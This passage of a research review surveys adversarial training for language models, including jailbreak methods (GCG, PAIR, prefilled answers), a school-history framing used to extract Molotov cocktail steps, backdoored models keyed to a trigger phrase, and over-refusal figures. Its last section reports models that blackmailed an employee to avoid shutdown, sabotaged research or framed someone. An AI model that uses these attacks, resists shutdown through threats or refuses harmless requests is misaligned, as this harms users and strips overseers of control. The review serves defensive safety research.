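The protection carried over well to nonsense strings but much less reliably to fluent rewrites, and Phi-3 Mini also became worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Phi-3 Mini did better when trained with the variant that left out ordinary requests. PAIR never succeeded against it, and it answered 90% of the harmless requests. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same kind of fine-tuning without attacks, resistance to GCG hardly changed, so the attacks were necessary for the gain.

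They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. All the models compared were versions of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high would give with only four models. The result is weak evidence about other models, and it does not cover PAIR.

Some of the models had apparently learned the style of the training requests, most of which were commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it also answered a polite request for bomb-making instructions. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same tendency when they chatted with their own models. Separating commands from polite questions classifies most of the training data correctly but has little to do with harm. Redwood suspected that its classifier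 relied on similar telltale signs.

Their measurements suggest a milder problem in the continuously trained models. On politely worded harmful requests, Mistral's failure rate fell from 42.5% to 15% after training, and Phi-3 Mini's from 25% to 10%. But the automatic judge sometimes marked harmful answers as safe, so the true rates may be higher.

Later work has tried to widen the method's coverage. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some text attacks while requiring similar computation. Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training also builds on the method and generates many more requests. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) partly explains why training on altered embeddings helps against text attacks. It proves a bound on the harm from text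 attacks for linear transformers, which are far simpler than the models people use. The bound gets smaller as training allows larger changes to the embeddings.

### Aiming at a known harmful behaviour

In July 2024, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, combined the two ideas. Casper's first version searched for any change that made the correct answer less likely. The targeted version searches for a change that makes a chosen harmful answer *ỹ* more likely:

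$$\min_{\delta_i}\ L\big(g(f(E(x_i))+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The model then learns to give the harmless answer despite the change to its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers spread through the network, because this usually worked better than attacking one. They changed only the request's activations, not the answer's.

They started with refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, and added attacks on both the embeddings and the four layers. These are the success rates of six attacks on Llama 3 8B:

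| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (an optimised string) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG after many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model was not trained on any of these attacks. It complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The last column combines attacks on the deeper layers with embedding attacks, so the table cannot show how much the deeper layers contributed. On Llama 2, where Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding attacks alone, training on the combination produced the most robust model on average. The untargeted method did about as well as the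 targeted one against some text attacks and much worse against others.

The researchers could still break the Llama 3 version by hand. One successful prompt mentioned a school history lesson, asked about the history of Molotov cocktails, and then asked how someone makes one. It was an ordinary question with no optimised string, rather like the past-tense requests that Hu and colleagues later discussed.

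In a harder test, Sheshadri and colleagues used five backdoored models, which other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. They fine-tuned the models to prefer harmless answers, without using the phrase, then scored their answers with a program that gives safer answers higher scores. With the phrase "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, one model scored −6.95 before fine-tuning, −1.27 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 2.78 after fine-tuning with targeted latent attacks. Without the phrase, the last version scored 3.92.

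This is good evidence of transfer to an input that training never included. A secret phrase has to act through the model's activations, and the search apparently found similar activations without the phrase. But another backdoored model scored only 0.00 with its phrase, against 3.95 without it, so the method did not always remove the behaviour completely. The researchers also held out only the trigger and not the kind of harm, since they knew roughly what the harmful answers looked like.

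Sheshadri and colleagues hoped the method would remove the parts of a model responsible for harmful behaviour, and they say their results support this idea but do not confirm it. An experiment on unlearning, which is training intended to remove knowledge, suggests that much of the knowledge remained. They trained models to forget dangerous facts about biology and computer security, then retrained them on just two examples of the forgotten material, up to 20 times. On average, this restored 75% of the lost performance in models trained without latent attacks and 60% in models trained with them.

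All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the method was sensitive to the choice of data, layers and size of change.

### What larger models gain

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2024; final version 2025) examined whether adversarial training generalises better in larger models. The researchers tested classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on six tasks, such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. They attacked the input text, mostly with GCG, which added ten nonsense tokens to each input without changing its correct label.

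Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against the attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in the same family. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. Larger models kept any advantage they had at the start, but adversarial training did not increase it.

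Howe and colleagues then tested the models on attacks absent from training:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG string at the end | String at the end, built by a weaker method (BEAST) | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG string at the end | GCG string 90% of the way through | Larger models kept most of their protection, and smaller ones often gained less |
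| GCG string at the end | GCG string at the start | No size was reliably protected |
| Random string at the end | GCG string at the end | Small models gained more than large ones |

The third row closely resembles Jia and Liang's 2017 result, in which a model trained on distracting sentences at the end of a paragraph failed when they moved to the start. The largest model in this part of the study had over 11 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as the standard BERT. The nonsense strings came from the same attack method, but the model had learned to handle them in one place without learning that they are irrelevant wherever they appear. Howe and colleagues ran the test with strings at the start only once per model because of the cost.

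The last row reverses an earlier finding. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, Zajac and colleagues reported that training on random strings protected models with more than 100 million parameters well against GCG but helped smaller ones much less. They suggested that this transfer between attacks might emerge with model size. The earlier experiment tried up to 10 random strings per example, while the later one tried between 1,024 and 2,048, and other parts of the training also changed. Transfer may therefore depend as much on training details as on size.

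Attackers also benefit from more computation. At every model size studied, when the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to keep a 2% success rate. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. They note that methods requiring less computation, such as latent attacks, might also help the defender.

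### Do internal attacks predict failures in text?

Casper said in his talk that he next wanted to test whether resistance to internal attacks predicts resistance to unforeseen text attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) ran that test on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B trained to forget dangerous biology. It compared five text attacks with six that changed a model's activations or parameters.

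Model versions that resisted changes to their embeddings or activations also tended to resist the text attacks. Fine-tuning attacks, which retrain the model on a few examples, gave a conservative estimate of the worst case. The better of two such attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack in 64 of the 65 versions.

The relationship was weaker for a text attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. The success of fine-tuning on harmless text and of deleting some parameters still tracked the secret attack's success, and the stronger fine-tuning attacks matched or exceeded it in 60 versions. Among nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of internal attacks and that of their own text attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. The success of internal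 attacks did track that of a commercial attack carried out over several turns of conversation.

The 65 versions are less informative than they sound. All but one are snapshots from eight training runs, eight from each, so many are near relatives, and Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal tests. Their results also provide no sign that latent training helped with this particular task. On a multiple-choice test of the forgotten biology, one unlearning method scored 34% after the best text attack and 57% after the best internal one. The same method with latent adversarial training scored 39% and 64%. (The original model scored 70% before any attack.)

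Internal attacks may be a good way to rank models when nobody has trained against those attacks, but this doesn't show that training against them prevents failures. Once developers train against them, a model can improve on this measure without improving equally against text attacks, just as a model can pass a test suite it has trained on.

Researchers nonetheless now use internal attacks to test models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used them on models whose training data left out texts related to biological threats. These models resisted internal attacks about as well as models with leading defences, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant documents in the prompt.

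### A region around known examples

Suppose latent training succeeds completely, so that an injury classifier still answers "injury" after any change of size ε or less to the activations of an injury scene in its training data. It will then catch any new scene whose activations are within that distance of a training injury, but successful training doesn't show which new scenes those are. A gunshot might produce activations close to those of a stabbing, while the scene in which a timer runs out above Jackie's legs might be far from every injury in the training data. Xhonneux and colleagues confirmed that the protection has limits. When they removed the restriction on the size of the change, the embedding attack broke all their models.

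For text, the guarantee is even narrower. The changes apply to the tokens already in the example, so the region contains only altered versions with the same number of tokens. GCG adds tokens and PAIR may rewrite the whole request, so both usually fall outside the region. The protection against GCG in these studies is therefore experimental evidence of how far the training generalises, and the uneven results against PAIR are as relevant as the good results against GCG.

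A larger ε covers more new cases but can also cross the category boundary. A knife that misses a hand and one that nicks it may produce similar activations, especially in the early layers that worked best for Casper and colleagues. If the region around the injury includes the near miss, training teaches the classifier to label both as injuries. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the general pattern in Gemma, which became more robust but less useful with larger perturbations during training.

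No single value of ε is likely to solve this, because the limit applies equally in every direction. Replacing the knife with a gun might move the activations a long way but should not change the answer, while replacing "nicked" with "missed" might move them very little but should reverse it. Abstract representations would reduce the problem if they placed all injuries close together and near misses further away, but a model that does not yet have the right concept may not represent them this way.

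A direct test would use latent attacks to train a classifier on blade injuries, then measure its errors on gunshots, falls and harmless kitchen scenes. It would also record how far each scene's activations lie from those of the nearest training example, to show whether the method catches new injuries only when their activations are close to those of familiar ones.

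## 2026: covering more requests and correcting the model's own answers

Training against changes inside a model protects a region around each training request, but many natural rewordings of the request lie outside that region. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that models trained to refuse harmful requests, including some trained adversarially, still answered many of those requests when they were reworded in the past tense. Developers can add the missed rewordings to the training data, but only after someone has noticed them.

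In February 2026, Hu and colleagues tried to cover natural requests in advance by generating many more of them. In October, *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) changed what a model learns from each failure.

### Generating natural requests

Hu and colleagues attribute high population robust risk to poor coverage of natural requests and a weak search around each one. Continuous adversarial training improves only the search.

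They expect gaps in coverage to be similar across models, because developers train most models on much of the same text. Natural requests that get past one model tend to get past others too, unlike nonsense strings optimised against one model, which often fail on others.

To write such requests, they used a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model works from left to right, so it predicts an answer from a request. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also start from a harmful answer and fill in a request likely to precede it. The procedure was:

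1. Take 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection, each with a matching harmful answer.
2. Hold the answer fixed and have the diffusion model LLaDA write 1,000 requests for it.
3. Put each request to the model that needs protection, and let an automatic judge score the reply for harm.
4. Keep the 16 requests per behaviour with the most harmful replies, which gives a training set of 1,600.
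5. Run continuous adversarial training on these requests.

The method is called distributional adversarial training, and its objective combines coverage and search:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

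The first average runs over harmful answers *y* and the requests *x* that the diffusion model writes for them. Inside it, δ is the embedding change from continuous adversarial training and *y*ᵣ is the refusal. Hu and colleagues limited only the number of search steps (20 or 40) and put no practical limit on the size of δ. The last term keeps the model's answers in ordinary conversations close to those of the original model θ₀. It uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

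### What each half contributed

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. To measure over-refusal they used a test by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, which contains 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

| Training | GCG succeeds | Random edits succeed | Diffusion-written requests succeed | Any of five attacks succeeds | XSTest questions answered |
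|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embedding search only | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Diffusion-written requests only | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Using either half alone left the model vulnerable to 88% of the requests. Combining them reduced this to 36%, and the model refused no more harmless questions than it did with the embedding search alone.

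The column for diffusion-written requests reports a fairly easy test of the combined method. The harmful behaviours were new, but the same generator had written the training requests, so the model could have learned something about the generator's style. Success against GCG and random edits is better evidence of transfer, since neither was in the training data. The five attacks do not include the rewordings and translations that motivated the work.

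The choice of requests also mattered. When Hu and colleagues trained on one request per behaviour, attacks with diffusion-written requests succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 22% when they trained on 16. When they instead trained on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 requests, which did not expose real failures, attacks succeeded 61% of the time, more often than after training on a single request that did.

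Akhondzadeh and colleagues later tested the released models with their own versions of the attacks and found the models less robust than first reported. At least one attack succeeded on 44% of requests for Qwen2.5 14B, where Hu and colleagues had reported 18%, and on 47% for Llama, where they had reported 36%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the PAIR attack. Hu and colleagues' version never succeeded against the trained Qwen model, while Akhondzadeh and colleagues' version succeeded 35% of the time. The later version was also twice as effective against the original Qwen model, so the low score first reported was partly due to a weak attack.

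In the same tests, the training hardly affected general knowledge. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. But the share of XSTest questions Qwen answered fell from 84% to 50%, and Llama's fell from 80% to 42.4%.

### What the 2Mε bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues also prove that a good generator keeps the training risk close to the risk on natural requests. Suppose the robust loss always lies between −*M* and *M*. Let *q*(*x* | *y*) be the true distribution of requests that lead to a harmful answer *y*, and let ε limit how far the generator's distribution is from it, averaged over harmful answers. The measure of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of requests. Then

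$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where *R*_diff is the risk on the generator's requests. To see why, suppose the distance is 0.05. The two distributions then share 95% of their probability, and only the other 5% can affect the difference. At worst, the loss is *M* on that part of one distribution and −*M* on that part of the other, so the averages differ by at most 0.05 × 2*M*.

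For a loss between 0 and 1, *M* is 1, so an ε of 0.05 allows a gap of 0.1. An ε of 0.5 allows a gap of 1, which guarantees nothing because two such risks can't differ by more than 1. The factor of 2 is needed only when losses can be negative. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a tighter general result for quantities between 0 and 1, which reduces the allowed gap here to ε. Even then, an ε of 0.5 would allow a risk of 0.1 on generated requests and 0.6 on natural ones.

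Nobody knows how large ε is, and Hu and colleagues treat it as an assumption. Measuring it would require the true probability of every request that could lead to a given harmful answer, but researchers have only samples. Almost every long request in a sample occurs only once, so even two samples from the same distribution would barely overlap. If a program can tell real requests from generated ones, ε must be at least a certain size. A program's failure to do so doesn't show that ε is small, because a better program might succeed. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used the same diffusion model to write test requests, and slightly over 1% of them were empty. If real requests are never empty, ε was at least about 0.01 for that set.

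The actual training also differs from the theorem's conditions. The loss is based on logarithms of probabilities, which have no lower limit, so developers would have to clip it to get a finite *M*. The 1,600 requests are the most effective ones, not a fair sample from the generator. And the proof covers only requests that lead to harmful answers, so a model that refuses everything would have a low risk on both sides of the inequality.

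Even if ε were tiny, the bound would concern an average, while a determined attacker looks for the worst request and can repeat it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe this risk in terms of the probability *pᵢ* that request *i* produces the unwanted behaviour. The probability of at least one failure in *n* requests is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

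A small test will probably miss a request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, but someone who sends it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Jones and colleagues use the ten riskiest requests in a test set to predict how risky the worst request in a much larger set will be. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method works only if the later requests come from the same distribution as the test. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026), success rates were 8 to 40 percentage points higher for an attacker with ten attempts than for a fixed set of requests.

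### Answers that begin badly

Better coverage gives a model more requests to refuse, but the refusal it learns can still be very narrow. Akhondzadeh and colleagues collected 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests from the Qwen model that Hu and colleagues trained, and 99.66% of them were the same sentence. The original model had given almost 100,000 different answers.

A model that always refuses in the same words may still recognise harmful requests well, but it has trouble when its answer begins differently. Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave the trained model the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. Without these tokens, it almost always refused. With eight of them, it never refused directly, and mostly produced loops or stopped abruptly. It gave harmful help in only a minority of cases, but it had not learned to refuse once a harmful answer had begun.

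They describe this with a recovery probability, the chance that an answer to request *x* ends in a refusal after it has begun with the words *w*:

$$r_\theta(x,w)=\Pr\big(\text{the finished answer refuses}\mid x,w\big)$$

Suppose a model starts with its standard refusal 99% of the time and with a different opening, *w*, the other 1%. Whether it always recovers after *w* and goes on to refuse, or never does, it refuses at least 99% of the time, so ordinary tests hardly distinguish the two cases. Training on a fixed refusal may not distinguish them at all, because the loss depends only on the model's predictions along that refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even if one always recovers after *w* and the other never does. Their proof assumes that a model's predictions after different openings can vary independently. In a real network, these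 predictions share parameters, so training on one opening can change behaviour after another.

### Learning from the answer to the plain request

Adversarial self-distillation trains the model on its own bad answers. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. Here both begin each round as the same model, and a round works like this:

1. Attack the current model in several ways and keep the attacks that succeed.
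2. Give the student an attacked request and let it write an answer.
3. Give the frozen teacher the original, plain request together with the student's answer so far. At each token, record which tokens the teacher considers likely to come next.
4. If a judge marks the student's answer as harmful, train the student towards the teacher's predictions.
5. Train the student on ordinary requests as well, so that it stays close to the teacher there.
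6. Use the trained student as the starting point for the next round.

If the student has begun to comply, the teacher is given a plain request that it would normally refuse, followed by the student's beginning. The teacher may therefore give more probability to words that steer the answer towards refusal, and the student learns how to continue from its own mistakes. For Llama, the researchers also gave the teacher a statement that the request was harmful and an instruction to refuse it.

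Let *pₜ*(*v*) be the student's probability for the next token *v* and *qₜ*(*v*) the teacher's, after the same partial answer. The loss at that point is

$$d(p_t,q_t)=\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

This is again a KL divergence, and it is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that the teacher assigns a low one. For example, if only two tokens are possible, and the student assigns 90% to the one that continues the harmful answer while the teacher assigns it 20%, the loss is about 1.15. If training lowers the student's probability to 30%, the loss falls to about 0.03. In practice, the calculation keeps the teacher's 100 most likely tokens and combines all the others.

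The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_h+\lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_b$$

where 𝓛ₕ averages *d* over the student's harmful answers, with a small correction for changes in the student since it wrote them, and 𝓛_b averages *d* over its answers to ordinary requests.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that the student's recovery probability differs from the teacher's by at most √(*K*/2), where *K* is the expected sum of *d* over the rest of the answer. If *K* is 0.02 and the teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. But *K* grows with the length of the answer. A difference of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives a *K* of 2, which makes the bound 1, so the student's recovery probability could be anything. The bound is also of little use if the teacher seldom recovers.

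Two other papers explore similar ideas. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes finding the point in an answer where a model would most readily continue with harmful content, then training the model to return to a refusal from there. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a model also learns from a frozen copy of itself, mainly so that it loses less reasoning ability during safety training.

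### Comparing the two methods

Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared the methods with the same attacks and the same judge. All figures are percentages:

| Model | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Diffusion-written requests succeed | Any of five attacks succeeds | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 91 | 92 | 98 | 100 | 84.0 |
| Qwen, distributional training | 6 | 35 | 11 | 44 | 50.0 |
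| Qwen, self-distillation | 0 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, both in turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 35.2 |
| Llama, original | 59 | 70 | 99 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Llama, distributional training | 2 | 38 | 15 | 47 | 42.4 |
| Llama, self-distillation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 44.0 |

The self-distilled models were much harder to break, but their training covered more of the attack types in the test. Their training attacks included GCG, PAIR, random edits and diffusion-written requests, all of which also appear in the test with different harmful behaviours. Hu and colleagues' models had not been trained on PAIR, so their 35% and 38% measure transfer to an unfamiliar attack, while the self-distilled models' 3% and 0% measure performance on new examples of a familiar one. The table therefore cannot show which method generalises better.

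The Llama score is also somewhat optimistic. The researchers ran ten rounds and reported the seventh because it had the lowest overall attack success rate on the test requests. The rate rose from 8% to 16% by the tenth round. Each model comes from a single training run.

The test with supplied openings more directly measures whether the model learned to turn back from a harmful answer, and its results are mixed. On Qwen, self-distillation produced more direct refusals than distributional training after every length of opening. On Llama, it did not. After an eight-token opening, both Llama versions continued with harmful help 9% of the time, and the distributionally trained version from Hu and colleagues refused directly more often, 16% against 6%.

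The cost to harmless questions was severe for Qwen. These are its refusal rates for some of the categories in XSTest, with 25 questions in each:

| Type of harmless question | Original | Distributional training | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a second, harmful meaning | 8% | 20% | 68% |
| Figures of speech | 4% | 28% | 64% |
| Harmful verbs with harmless targets | 4% | 36% | 80% |
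| Definitions | 0% | 76% | 92% |
| Historical events | 0% | 56% | 44% |

The first three categories depend on recognising when a harmful-sounding word has a harmless meaning, as in "kill time", and self-distillation did much worse on them than distributional training. This suggests that the model was reacting partly to vocabulary. The measure is strict, though, because almost all of the answers it counted as refusals were indirect refusals, and some contained real help. For example, when asked how to kill a Python process, the model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands.

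In a one-round experiment on Llama, removing the term for ordinary requests cut the overall attack success rate from 98% to 1%, but the model answered none of the 250 harmless questions.

### What a fall in harmful answers is worth

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse manipulative political requests. Its rate of unsafe answers on three collections of quite different harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals on XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal, rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from a general readiness to refuse rather than from transfer to new kinds of harm.

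Adding missed rewordings to the training data can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of reworded harmful requests, then tested it on other harmful requests. When refusals made up 5% of the data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model's refusal rate for harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 30% of the data, that refusal rate reached 61%.

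How much over-refusal is acceptable depends on how bad a harmful answer is and how common each kind of request is. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, provide figures for a rough calculation. They trained Llama 3 8B on harmful requests it sometimes answered, with or without an equal number of harmless requests written to look like attacks. The last column is calculated from their results and assumes that users send equal numbers of both kinds:

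| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes refused | Extra refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | – |
| Hardest harmful requests | 2.1% | 83.8% | 6.5 |
| Hardest harmful requests and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 4.2 |
| Random harmful requests and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 2.1 |

If harmless look-alikes are 100 times as common as harmful requests, the figure in the second row becomes about 650 refusals per harmful answer prevented. A developer might accept that to prevent instructions that could lead to mass deaths, but probably not to prevent rude jokes. In either case, the model has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Before training, its refusal rate was about 66 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. After training on the hardest requests alone, the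 difference was only 14 points.

A model that resists more attacks without refusing more harmless requests would be stronger evidence of a better category boundary. Self-distillation achieved this on Llama. After three rounds, at least one attack succeeded on 34% of requests and the model answered 60% of XSTest, compared with 47% and 42.4% for distributional training. No fully tested round did so on Qwen. For Llama, half of the harmless training requests resembled harmful ones and came from sources other than XSTest, while Qwen trained only on ordinary harmless requests. That may explain the difference, although other training settings also changed.

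Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied why including ordinary harmless data in safety training doesn't fully prevent models from refusing harmless requests. Harmful requests also contain harmless wording, such as "Can you help me" or a mention of making a video, and training can teach a model to associate this wording with refusal. They removed the harmful content from their training requests and kept the rest. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these cleaned requests before safety training and 71% after it, even though that training included general harmless data.

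When 248 harmless requests of this kind replaced about 22,000 general ones, refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%, while the success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1% to 8%. The cleaned requests show the model which features of a harmful case do not make it harmful, as the missing kitchen scenes would have done in the invented injury example.

López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model on pairs of political requests that share a topic but differ in what they ask for. On 1,539 pairs from a separate set of prompts, wrong refusals fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned something about the boundary between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer, since it had to treat similar requests differently. But the same procedure produced the training and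 test pairs, and earlier work on edited sentence pairs found that such gains may not carry over to data from other sources.

They chose political persuasion because the right boundary depends on who uses the model. A civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need different rules for requests about the same election. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training that penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards helpful ones. The model can then give partial help with a borderline request instead of having to either answer fully or refuse. The designers then have to set the boundary for answers instead of requests.

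## 2024 to 2026: training on correct actions or on the reasons for them

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading email, editing files and running programs. Like a chatbot, it can give a harmful answer, but it can also take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Developers can train it on examples of correct actions in such situations, but they again have to ask whether it has learned the reasons for those actions or only the actions themselves.

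Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models to show unwanted behaviour in response to a trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour with adversarial training. They found that adversarial training could instead teach a model to recognise its trigger better, which hid the behaviour during tests without removing it.

### Ten thousand correct responses

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in invented scenarios. In one scenario, an agent learns from company email that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

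Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to fix this. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. They measured its average rate of misconduct in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

Almost all of the model's safety training was ordinary conversation without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations this training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the agent had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

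The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not use the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. Its misconduct rate fell only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the correct action in a very similar situation.

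The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the resulting responses. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%.

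The assistant behaved correctly in both sets of responses, but it reasoned differently. In a response written without the instructions, an AI that inspects damaged ships weighs its goals at length and then rules out sabotaging a rival system in a sentence or two. In a response written with the instructions, an AI tempted to falsify performance data lists its obligations, calls the performance measure unfair, and decides to object through proper channels.

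### Advice to people facing dilemmas

In the most efficient training data, the user faced the dilemma instead of the assistant. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asked the assistant for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure and suggests ways to speed up approval.

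Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. These are the results for Sonnet 4:

| Training data | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct actions (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct actions with ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | about 3% |
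| The same, with more data (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

The last two rows come from an experiment that left out one step at a time from the process of writing the advice. In the full process, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, and answered it under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude then reread the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without that final rewrite, the training produced almost no improvement.

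Kutasov and colleagues describe the advice as far from the test, and it is far in form, because the assistant only talks and has no decision of its own to make. But the writing process began with a summary of the fault they wanted to correct, which was a willingness to take extreme action in the model's own interest, and with a request for principles relevant to that fault. The researchers therefore kept the test situation out of training, but not the kind of fault. Leave-out testing would exclude that whole kind of fault from training.

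They also tried training on texts written like ordinary internet documents and fiction instead of chat transcripts. Training on a large collection of texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which strengthens those of the model's own responses that score well.

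### When the training resembles the test

Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on those scenarios.

If a model has not been trained on close copies of the blackmail test, threatening an employee in the test probably reflects a general tendency that could also lead to misconduct elsewhere. Training on close copies can lower the score but leave most of that tendency in place, so developers lose a warning sign. Luz de Araujo and Roth gave a similar reason for not training on test suites.

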